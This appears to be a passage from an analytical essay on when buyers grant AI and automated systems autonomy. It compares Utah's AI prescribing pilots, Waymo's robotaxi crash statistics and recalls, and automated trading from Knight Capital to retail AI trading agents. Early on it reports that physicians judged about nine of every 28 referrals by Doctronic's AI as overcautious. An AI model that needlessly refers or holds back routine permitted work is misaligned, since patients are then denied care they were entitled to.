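### What reviewers found and what the board objected to

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives Doctronic's results after five months. Out of every 100 renewal requests, the AI recommended approving 72 and referred 28 to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other six. They considered about nine of the 28 referrals overcautious.

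For every 100 requests, an AI acting alone would therefore have sent out six renewals that a physician would have held back. Its 91% agreement on renewals would also fall short of Nolla's 95% threshold. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation for the medical licensing board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, the AI could meet a 95% threshold only by agreeing with physicians more often than they agree among themselves. The disagreements seem to have been mild. The office reported no serious safety incidents in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update, after about three months of use, and Doctronic had rated none of the disputed cases above "minor-to-moderate risk".

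Agreement is still an imperfect measure of safety, because the physicians judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If it had not asked about dizziness, for example, they might have missed a reason for concern. Access to the patient's health record would help, and in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) the office considered requiring it. A reviewer may also approve the AI's recommendations out of habit, as Claude Code users did with permission prompts. Having two physicians review each acne prescription independently should reduce that risk.

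In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment to adjust the dose, check for side effects and confirm the drug still works. Without one, it said, patients may stay on outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal. Physician approval answers the board's concern only for the first stage. In the second, physicians would review renewals soon after the AI issued them, and in the third they would check only a random sample. The officials also relied on the AI's questions about side effects,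 interactions and whether the treatment was working.

The main disagreement is whether those questions amount to a reassessment. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal. A clinician then has to judge whether the drug caused it. An AI can reliably ask about a rash and still misjudge what it means. The state involved the board more in the acne pilot. Nolla met the board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees Nolla's reviews.

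### What 500 patients can reveal

Even if Nolla's AI treats 500 patients and none of them is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be above zero. If each patient independently has a chance *q* of being seriously harmed, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* patients is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on *q* of roughly 3/*n*, which is the highest rate still reasonably consistent with seeing no serious harm.

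| Patients, none harmed | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm | Chance of seeing any harm if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Nearly 100% |

Even if 500 cases pass without serious harm, the true rate could therefore still be one patient in 200. The upper bound for Nolla should be slightly higher, because physicians approve the first 100 prescriptions and would block some of the AI's mistakes. The 400 patients who follow give an upper bound of about 0.75%. Robotaxi companies can collect evidence over millions of miles, which is far more than a pilot with a few hundred patients can provide.

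The hard-stop test is weaker than it sounds for the same reason. If only ten of the first 100 patients should be turned away and the AI catches all ten, it could still miss about a quarter of such patients in the long run. An AI that disagrees with physicians in five of 100 cases could also disagree in about 10% of cases in the long run.

These calculations also assume that patients' risks are independent and that somebody notices each harm, but neither is certain. If the AI mistakes a rare skin condition for acne, it may do so every time, but the first 500 patients may include nobody with that condition. A patient who reacts badly to a cream might stop using it without telling anyone.

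A small trial may still be enough for acne creams. Peeling skin heals, so a reaction rate of 0.6% would be tolerable, but the same rate of major bleeding from avoidable errors would be alarming. To show that the bleeding rate was below 0.1%, the state would need to follow about 3,000 patients on blood thinners and find no such bleeding. The choice of drugs therefore protects Nolla's patients more than the number of cases does.

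### Different evidence for the state, company and patient

The state relies on agreement rates, monthly company reports and, increasingly, outside evaluators. In its three-month update, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages. The office was allowing the trial in order to find out whether the AI was useful.

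The companies had run their own tests before they started. Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 online urgent-care visits and reported that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, but the top diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent care also differs from renewing a prescription that someone has taken for years. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* puts its agreement with doctors at over 96%.

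Patients can't check much of this, and many probably decide on price and convenience. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, while a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Some patients may take the state's permission as a sign that the AI is safe, though the office stresses it doesn't endorse the products.

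If something goes wrong, the patient suffers the injury but can sue. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, and the state requires companies in these pilots to carry such insurance or insure themselves. The companies therefore bear some of the loss, unlike a shop whose customers never find out that its AI agent gave a wrong answer. How much is unclear. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts had not settled whether a company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

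Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a product after approval with less scrutiny than the original version faced. Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control. Hormonal contraceptives can in rare cases cause blood clots, so a good record with creams would be weak evidence that an AI should prescribe contraceptives.

### An older autonomous eye test

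Medicine had an autonomous AI long before these pilots, when the FDA cleared IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, in 2018. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. No physician has to read the pictures. The software only gives a result, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here.

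Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that developed the software, and his colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites before the FDA cleared it. They compared its results with those of an independent reading centre, which used more detailed images. The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, above targets fixed in advance. Comparison with an independent reading is a stronger test than asking physicians whether they agree with an AI that collected the information they see. The software still missed about one in eight patients with more than mild disease, which is a substantial error rate.

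A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who can correct it. A missed case is more dangerous, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so next year's test may catch it in time. The company accepts liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. By contrast, the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's prescribing pilots, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state therefore supervises the tests while patients are already using the AI.

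The eye test spread slowly despite good evidence and clear liability. Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 American insurance claims for AI retinopathy screening up to mid-2023, though more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. Their data missed some patients, and use has probably grown since. Payment may be part of the problem. Holland & Knight report that Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, proposed in July 2026 to move retinal AI to a new payment track in 2027. A clinic that can trust the software still has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and get paid for the result.

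## Robotaxis

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself with nobody at the wheel. In California alone, people took 4.08 million driverless rides between July and September 2026. Passengers can't inspect the driving software, they have no time to respond if it makes a mistake at speed, and nobody can undo a crash. These rides are a counterexample to the claim that buyers grant autonomy only where they can check and reverse an agent's work.

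### Rides, miles and cities

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the most established American operator. On 1 September, it had a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month*). By the end of June, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety data. In California, Waymo provided 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to an analysis of figures from California's utilities commission (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In June, Waymo launched a $29.99 monthly subscription for its most frequent riders (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*).

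Rivals publish less data. Amazon's Zoox has to report its crashes to the federal government but not its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate its crash rate. Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. In China, Baidu reported 3.1 million driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, so passengers' willingness to ride isn't limited to one company or country.

### Crash rates

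The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers at every severity level tested. The largest reduction was in vehicle-to-vehicle collisions at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent.

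Waymo applies the same method to newer data on its website. It calculates the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where it drives most. For the injury-crash benchmark, it also assumes that 32% of crashes go unreported. The table gives crashes per million miles up to June 2026, regardless of fault.

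| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent, and those that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent.

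Waymo has a stake in the results of its own safety studies, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, did a separate one. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of individual crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. These judgements were subjective, and the mileage data still came from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing only the mix of crash types. It doesn't measure crash rates, but its results are consistent with large reductions in crashes at intersections.

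The two injury figures, 82% and 81%, agree less closely than they seem to. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their benchmark covers a wider urban area, isn't weighted towards busy streets and includes no adjustment for unreported crashes. They also counted fewer of Waymo's own crashes as injuries. Waymo does better than the benchmark under both methods, but the size of its advantage in a given city depends heavily on which benchmark is used. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35%.

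Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in those crashes were empty. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This supports the claim that the cars drive well, but it doesn't account for the miles they drive without a passenger. In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles last summer without a rider. If that share applied everywhere, Waymo's injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be about 66% below the human rate per mile, instead of 82%. This adjustment is too harsh when a robotaxi replaces an ordinary taxi, which also drives around empty, but reasonable when it replaces a private car.

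The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo's insurance data partly address a related worry about older cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest vehicles.

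### Why deaths are harder to measure

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that Waymo's sample is too small. Whether it is large enough depends on how many crashes we would expect in Waymo's own miles and how far the actual number falls below that, not on how small the sample is next to the 222 billion human miles in the IIHS comparison.

Suppose human drivers have *h* crashes of some kind per mile, and a robotaxi's true rate is a fraction *k* of that. Over *n* miles we expect *hn* crashes at the human rate and *khn* from the robotaxi. The square root of a count of rare events has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence, the two square roots need to be about 2.8 standard deviations apart, or 1.4. Solving for *n* gives

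*n* ≈ 2 / [*h*(1 − √*k*)²]

The next table applies this to the human rates above, using Waymo's benchmark for serious injuries and Teoh and colleagues' for the rest.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed if the robotaxi has 80% fewer | Miles needed if it has 50% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 4.06 | 1.6 million | 5.7 million |
| With any injury | 1.49 | 4.4 million | 16 million |
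| With serious injury or death | 0.21 | 31 million | 110 million |
| Fatal | 0.022 | 300 million | 1.1 billion |

These figures are rough, especially where the expected count is small, but they explain why Waymo can be confident about injuries and yet doesn't report deaths separately. Waymo's stated reason is that it hasn't driven far enough. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic for *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it would take a billion miles to learn about deaths.

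Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result over that distance.

### What replaces checking and undoing

The crash record is the main substitute for checking each trip, but it is reliable only while conditions stay similar. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, and Koopman warned in Streetsblog (2026) that a big software change may bring new problems. The published crash comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has since had some of its most serious trouble.

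Regulators can limit the harm while the safety record is still short. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public, much as Utah loosens physicians' oversight of AI prescribing in stages. In August 2026 the state allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties, up from five in its previous filing. Waymo also operates its cars only in areas it has mapped and under conditions it has approved. This caps losses because the company can exclude a road or a type of weather until the software can handle it.

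When a car's software is uncertain about a scene, it can contact a remote employee for information. This happened 161,824 times in California between July and September, or about once every 200 miles. The software has to detect that it needs help, as does a coding agent that pauses to ask a question, so remote assistance won't prevent mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

Crash victims can claim compensation from the company that runs the robotaxi service, which gives it a reason to prevent crashes. Somebody hit by a car knows that it happened and usually whose car it was, whereas a customer wrongly denied a refund may never find out that the decision was a mistake. Robotaxi companies therefore bear more of the loss from their mistakes than many companies that use AI customer service agents do.

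Software recalls are the closest thing robotaxis have to an undo function. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road, and the company restricted its whole fleet the same day. Waymo could act that quickly because it owned all 3,791 affected vehicles and didn't have to notify thousands of separate owners, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. A human driver who learns from a flood doesn't pass the lesson on to other drivers. But the recall changed only how the cars would behave in future, and it could not have reversed a death.

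### The end of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. State officials said the company hadn't at first shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged her, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide that month, and General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024.

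The dispute over the video was so damaging because companies report their own crashes. If regulators think a company has hidden the worst part of one crash, they have less reason to believe its figures for the others. Nobody can undo an injury, but an operator can preserve the evidence regulators use to decide whether to let it keep operating.

A single crash can end a programme even without concealment. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes, Cruise's and one in 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes involved. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a parked SUV and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Two federal agencies opened investigations, but Waymo's service continued.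 We can't tell how much this was due to the milder injuries and how much to the company's handling of the crash.

### School buses and closed freeways

Recalls are useful only if the new software works. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, and it finished installing the fix on 17 November. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began to investigate a year later whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, and crash rates don't include this kind of error unless a car hits a child.

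Waymo has had a similar problem on freeways. In May 2026 it stopped using them because cars had driven into closed construction zones, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports at least 13 incidents. Freeway service began to return at the end of July. In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over closed freeway lanes. It issued a separate recall because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo had no final fix for the freeway problem by late November, so its cars were off freeways again.

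The first pause seems to have briefly cost Waymo some riders. In California, weekly rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 in April to 315,000 in June and an average of 288,000 in July and August, then reached a record 357,000 in September. Hubbard notes that the dip coincides with the pause. If the pause caused it, the most likely reason is that the service became less useful, since a trip across Los Angeles takes much longer on ordinary streets. Fear is a less likely reason, because frightened passengers would probably not have returned in record numbers within weeks of the cars going back on freeways. Summer travel may also have contributed to the dip, and the figures don't yet cover the November recalls.

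### Passengers and everyone else

An early 2025 survey by the American motoring association AAA found that only 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving car to carry them, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Robotaxi users are a small group, and their behaviour doesn't show that the majority has changed its mind. Many of the drivers surveyed lived in places without robotaxis and had never had the chance to try one.

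Riding in a robotaxi may make people more confident in its safety than the experience justifies. Someone who takes 500 average rides in California covers a little over 2,000 miles. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a crash with serious injury or death about once in five million miles, so even a dangerous robotaxi would almost certainly complete all 500 rides without one. Passengers can tell whether the car brakes smoothly and finds the right address, but to judge the risk of serious injury they depend on statistics that few of them will have read.

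Cyclists and pedestrians don't get to choose whether to accept robotaxis, and what is convenient for a passenger may be dangerous for them. Streetsblog quotes a critic who says that Waymo cars often pull into bike lanes to pick people up because customers expect it. A San Francisco cyclist is suing the company after a passenger getting out in a bike lane opened a door into the cyclist. Waymo's data show nine crashes with injured cyclists, where the human benchmark predicts 65. In the smaller IIHS sample, Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the margin of error ran from 62% lower to more than three times higher.

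California cities can object to robotaxis but can't refuse them, because state agencies grant the permits. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that after Waymo cars killed animals, the San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether to allow the cars. More rides in San Francisco are therefore evidence that passengers and the state accept robotaxis, but not that the city does.

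People also disagree about what standard the cars should meet. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety officials, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than human drivers is not good enough. Neither view depends on reversibility, since crashes are equally permanent whoever is driving.

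### A delay or a lasting barrier

Google began working on driverless cars in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Coding agents went from novelty to hours of unsupervised work much faster. Irreversibility doesn't explain the whole difference, because for most of those 11 years the cars weren't good enough, and buyers had no finished product to refuse.

Irreversibility determines how low the error rate must be. In the earlier example, it was worth letting a coding agent work alone even though it made a mistake in one task out of ten. Passengers would not accept a taxi that crashed on one trip in ten. Measuring a very low error rate takes years, and until the rate is known, a company has good reason to keep trained operators in the cars. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough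 to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. By the estimates above, that was far too few miles to detect differences in serious injuries.

Members of the public first rode in Waymo's cars years before anybody could show that the cars caused fewer serious injuries. In 2020 the cars drove only 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver. The first riders must have relied on the company's testing, the state's permission or their own impression of the ride. The idea that irreversibility stopped mattering once companies could demonstrate reliability therefore fits Waymo's later growth but not its first riders. The injury statistics may have mattered more to regulators deciding how far the service could spread.

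Waymo began service in Denver in September, but its crash record comes from cities that get hardly any snow. If Waymo operates through the Denver winter, passengers will have to decide whether to ride before the cars have driven enough miles in snow for them to judge how safe the cars are in it.

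## Automated trading

A trading firm can see within seconds whether a trade has made or lost money, whereas measuring how often robotaxis injure people takes years. But a completed trade is normally final, so trades are easy to verify and hard to reverse. Programs have still bought and sold securities for decades without a person approving each order. This is evidence against the earlier formula, which suggests that buyers need both verifiability and reversibility before they grant autonomy.

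Most automated trading programs follow fixed rules and are not AI agents. But the firms that run them still had to decide whether to let them trade without human involvement, so their experience is relevant to where buyers accept AI autonomy.

### How an order reaches the market

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 100,000 shares that cost about $20 each. One order that large would push up the price, so the broker's program divides it:

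1. The program receives the fund's order, known as the parent order, and decides how much of it to buy now.
2. It creates a smaller child order, such as 200 shares at no more than $20.01.
3. Automatic checks reject the child order if its price or size is outside set limits or if it looks like a duplicate.
4. Another check adds up what the customer and the broker have already committed, and rejects the order if the total would exceed a credit or capital limit.
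5. The exchange matches the order with a seller and reports the trade.
6. The program subtracts the 200 shares from the parent order and stops when none are left to buy.

The program can cancel the order until the exchange finds a seller. After that, the broker can only sell the shares at the current price. If the price is $19.90, selling the 200 shares costs $22 plus fees. Getting out of a small trade is therefore cheap in a busy market, but a huge one is expensive because selling so many shares pushes the price down.

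The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made checks like those in steps 3 and 4 compulsory with its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that give customers such access. Firms may also have a kill switch, which stops a program from sending orders and cancels any that are still open but does not affect completed trades.

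Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, but only in narrow circumstances. Under the rules in force in 2012, the price had to be far from a reference price, with a threshold of 30% when one event affected twenty or more stocks. Buying a thousand times too many shares at a normal price didn't qualify. The price requirement protects the other party to the trade, since someone who sold at a fair price may already have spent the money on other shares.

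### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million because of an error in its order router, SMARS, which split orders into smaller ones and sent them out. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

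The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written code to take part. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter Power Peg used to track whether a parent order was complete, and didn't test the function again. When Knight installed the new code in late July 2012, a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

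Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal to stop. In response to 212 customer orders, SMARS sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

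Knight had warnings before it made any of these trades. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the opening, senior staff could see positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen neither displayed it nor sent alerts. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the problem while SMARS kept trading. They tried the standard software remedy of restoring an earlier version, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. But the fault was in the earlier version, so this activated Power Peg on those servers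 too.

Knight could therefore measure the damage almost immediately but still failed to limit it. In the earlier formula, *d* should count only the errors that someone catches in time to act, so displaying a loss on a screen doesn't by itself raise *d*.

### What a loss cap could have saved

Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. Knight lost about 7% of their value. The table uses these averages to estimate what would have happened if SMARS had automatically stopped at various limits.

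| Automatic limit on unwanted positions | Time until trading stops | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 second | $0.1 million |
| $200 million | 80 seconds | $14 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

These are rough estimates, because the positions won't have grown steadily and smaller ones would have been easier to sell. A $2 million limit would probably also have interrupted legitimate trading, because the account held positions from other sources. But even the $200 million limit would have prevented about 97% of the loss without reversing any trades. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

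Most of the trades stood because prices had not moved far enough for them to be cancelled. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved at least 30% from the opening. The SEC counted 37 stocks in which Knight made more than half the trades and the price moved by more than 10%, so most of the 154 stocks probably moved far less than 30%.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, much less than the trading loss Knight bore itself. Knight therefore had a stronger financial reason to prevent the error than a company whose customer service agent misleads people. It had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices, but it fixed only the system involved. A buyer who bears the whole loss may still grant more autonomy than its controls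 justify.

### Why trading firms don't wait for approval

Competition on speed best explains why firms accept autonomy despite this risk. A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, and earns the small difference between its two prices. Suppose it offers shares at $20.01 and news raises their value to $20.10. A program can withdraw the offer in milliseconds. If a person needs five seconds to approve the new price, faster traders will buy at the old one, and the market maker will lose nine cents a share.

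The earlier formula for approval assumed that the benefit *B* would still be there when the person answered. If only a share *s* of it survives the delay, approving one trade is worth

*sB* − *a* − *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

When *s* is close to zero, this is negative even if the person catches every error. The number of trades also matters. SMARS made about 1,500 trades a second during its failure, and approving that many at two seconds each would take 3,000 people.

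Firms therefore rely on loss caps and on software that checks trades in advance, neither of which slows trading noticeably. This reasoning applies only where delay is expensive. A pension fund that reviews its holdings every three months loses very little by asking a committee first, so irreversibility should still count against autonomy there.

### AI agents for ordinary investors

Several American brokers began letting customers use AI agents to trade in 2026. Robinhood first let customers connect outside agents such as Claude in May. In late September it introduced agents inside its own app, available to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives "Buy $200 of Ford stock" as an example of a simple instruction. Customers can also have an agent check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions are met.

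According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, an outside agent can look up a price, simulate an order to see any warnings, place the order, and cancel it while it is still open. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app version before its release, states that switching the agent off doesn't reverse orders it has already submitted.

Robinhood's main protection is a loss cap. The agent trades from a separate account that the customer funds, and the customer can limit the size of each trade, much as Walmart's shoppers can limit an agent's spending. Losses can still exceed the cap, because some options strategies can lose more than the original investment. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can also read information about all of the customer's Robinhood accounts. Limiting the money in one account doesn't prevent that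 information from leaking.

According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, agents in the app need customer approval by default, but customers can turn this requirement off. An outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask.

Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money* compares the disclosures of five platforms. Coinbase gives the agent a separate account, with limits on capital, assets and trade size. Webull connects the agent to the customer's main account. Public asks the customer to approve each agent before it starts, and SoFi lets customers test trading rules on past prices. All five leave the investment risk with the customer. The fund that protects American investors when a broker fails doesn't cover an agent's bad trades, so customers are unlikely to be compensated for them.

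Customers have been trying these agents, but with little of their money so far. Robinhood told Roberts that more than 150,000 customers, about 0.5% of its total, had opened accounts for agents by late September. In October those accounts held over $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call. That is about 0.06% of the assets on Robinhood's platform and roughly $1,700 per account, or less if many more accounts had opened by then. Customers may be deliberately limiting their losses, or they may be new to the product.

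Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day on Robinhood. That would be 200 per account, so the figure probably includes requests such as price checks. The head of the American business at Moomoo, a rival broker, estimated that agents could account for about 20% of trading volume by the end of the year. Neither company's figures show how many customers let agents trade without approval. But in a February 2026 study, Anthropic found highly autonomous cryptocurrency trading among its customers' agents.

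Convenience explains this interest better than competition on speed does. The employee agreement lets scheduled tasks run at most once a minute, which is extremely slow by a market maker's standards. In *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, 19-year-old investor Dean Ahrens said it was nice to make money "without having to lift a finger." His agent looks for large trades that probably come from institutions and follows them. His account grew from $3,000 to $8,000 over a few months.

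That result is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the agent is any good. Suppose a strategy's average profit per trade is one-fiftieth of the standard deviation of its results, and the trades are independent. For the average to be two standard errors above zero, the number of trades has to be about

*n* = (2 × 50)² = 10,000

A firm that makes 10,000 trades a day could learn as much in one day as someone who trades twice a day would in about 20 years. Trading is therefore much less verifiable for an individual than for a market maker, even though both can see their balance at any time. The Wall Street Journal's story also cites a working paper in which AI models recommended concentrated portfolios and didn't appear to do better than passive benchmarks.

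Regulators mostly worry about supervision and responsibility. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned that agents could act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. In June, two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC what brokers are responsible for and who is accountable for agents' trades. The market access rule doesn't settle these questions, because an agent can make a bad investment without exceeding any price or credit limit.

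In Sweden, the broker Avanza offers wealthier clients a service in which an algorithm picks shares. Because Avanza is a licensed firm, it has to assess whether the service suits the client and deal with complaints. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* points out that savers who build their own agents lose these protections.

Loss caps on individual accounts also don't limit what many agents do together. If agents use similar models and the same public data, they may all try to sell the same shares at once, as some professional funds did in 2007. Each customer's loss might stay within the cap while the combined sales push prices down for everyone. For now the sums are small. The total in Robinhood's agent accounts in October was about 4% of the value of the positions that Knight built up in 45 minutes.
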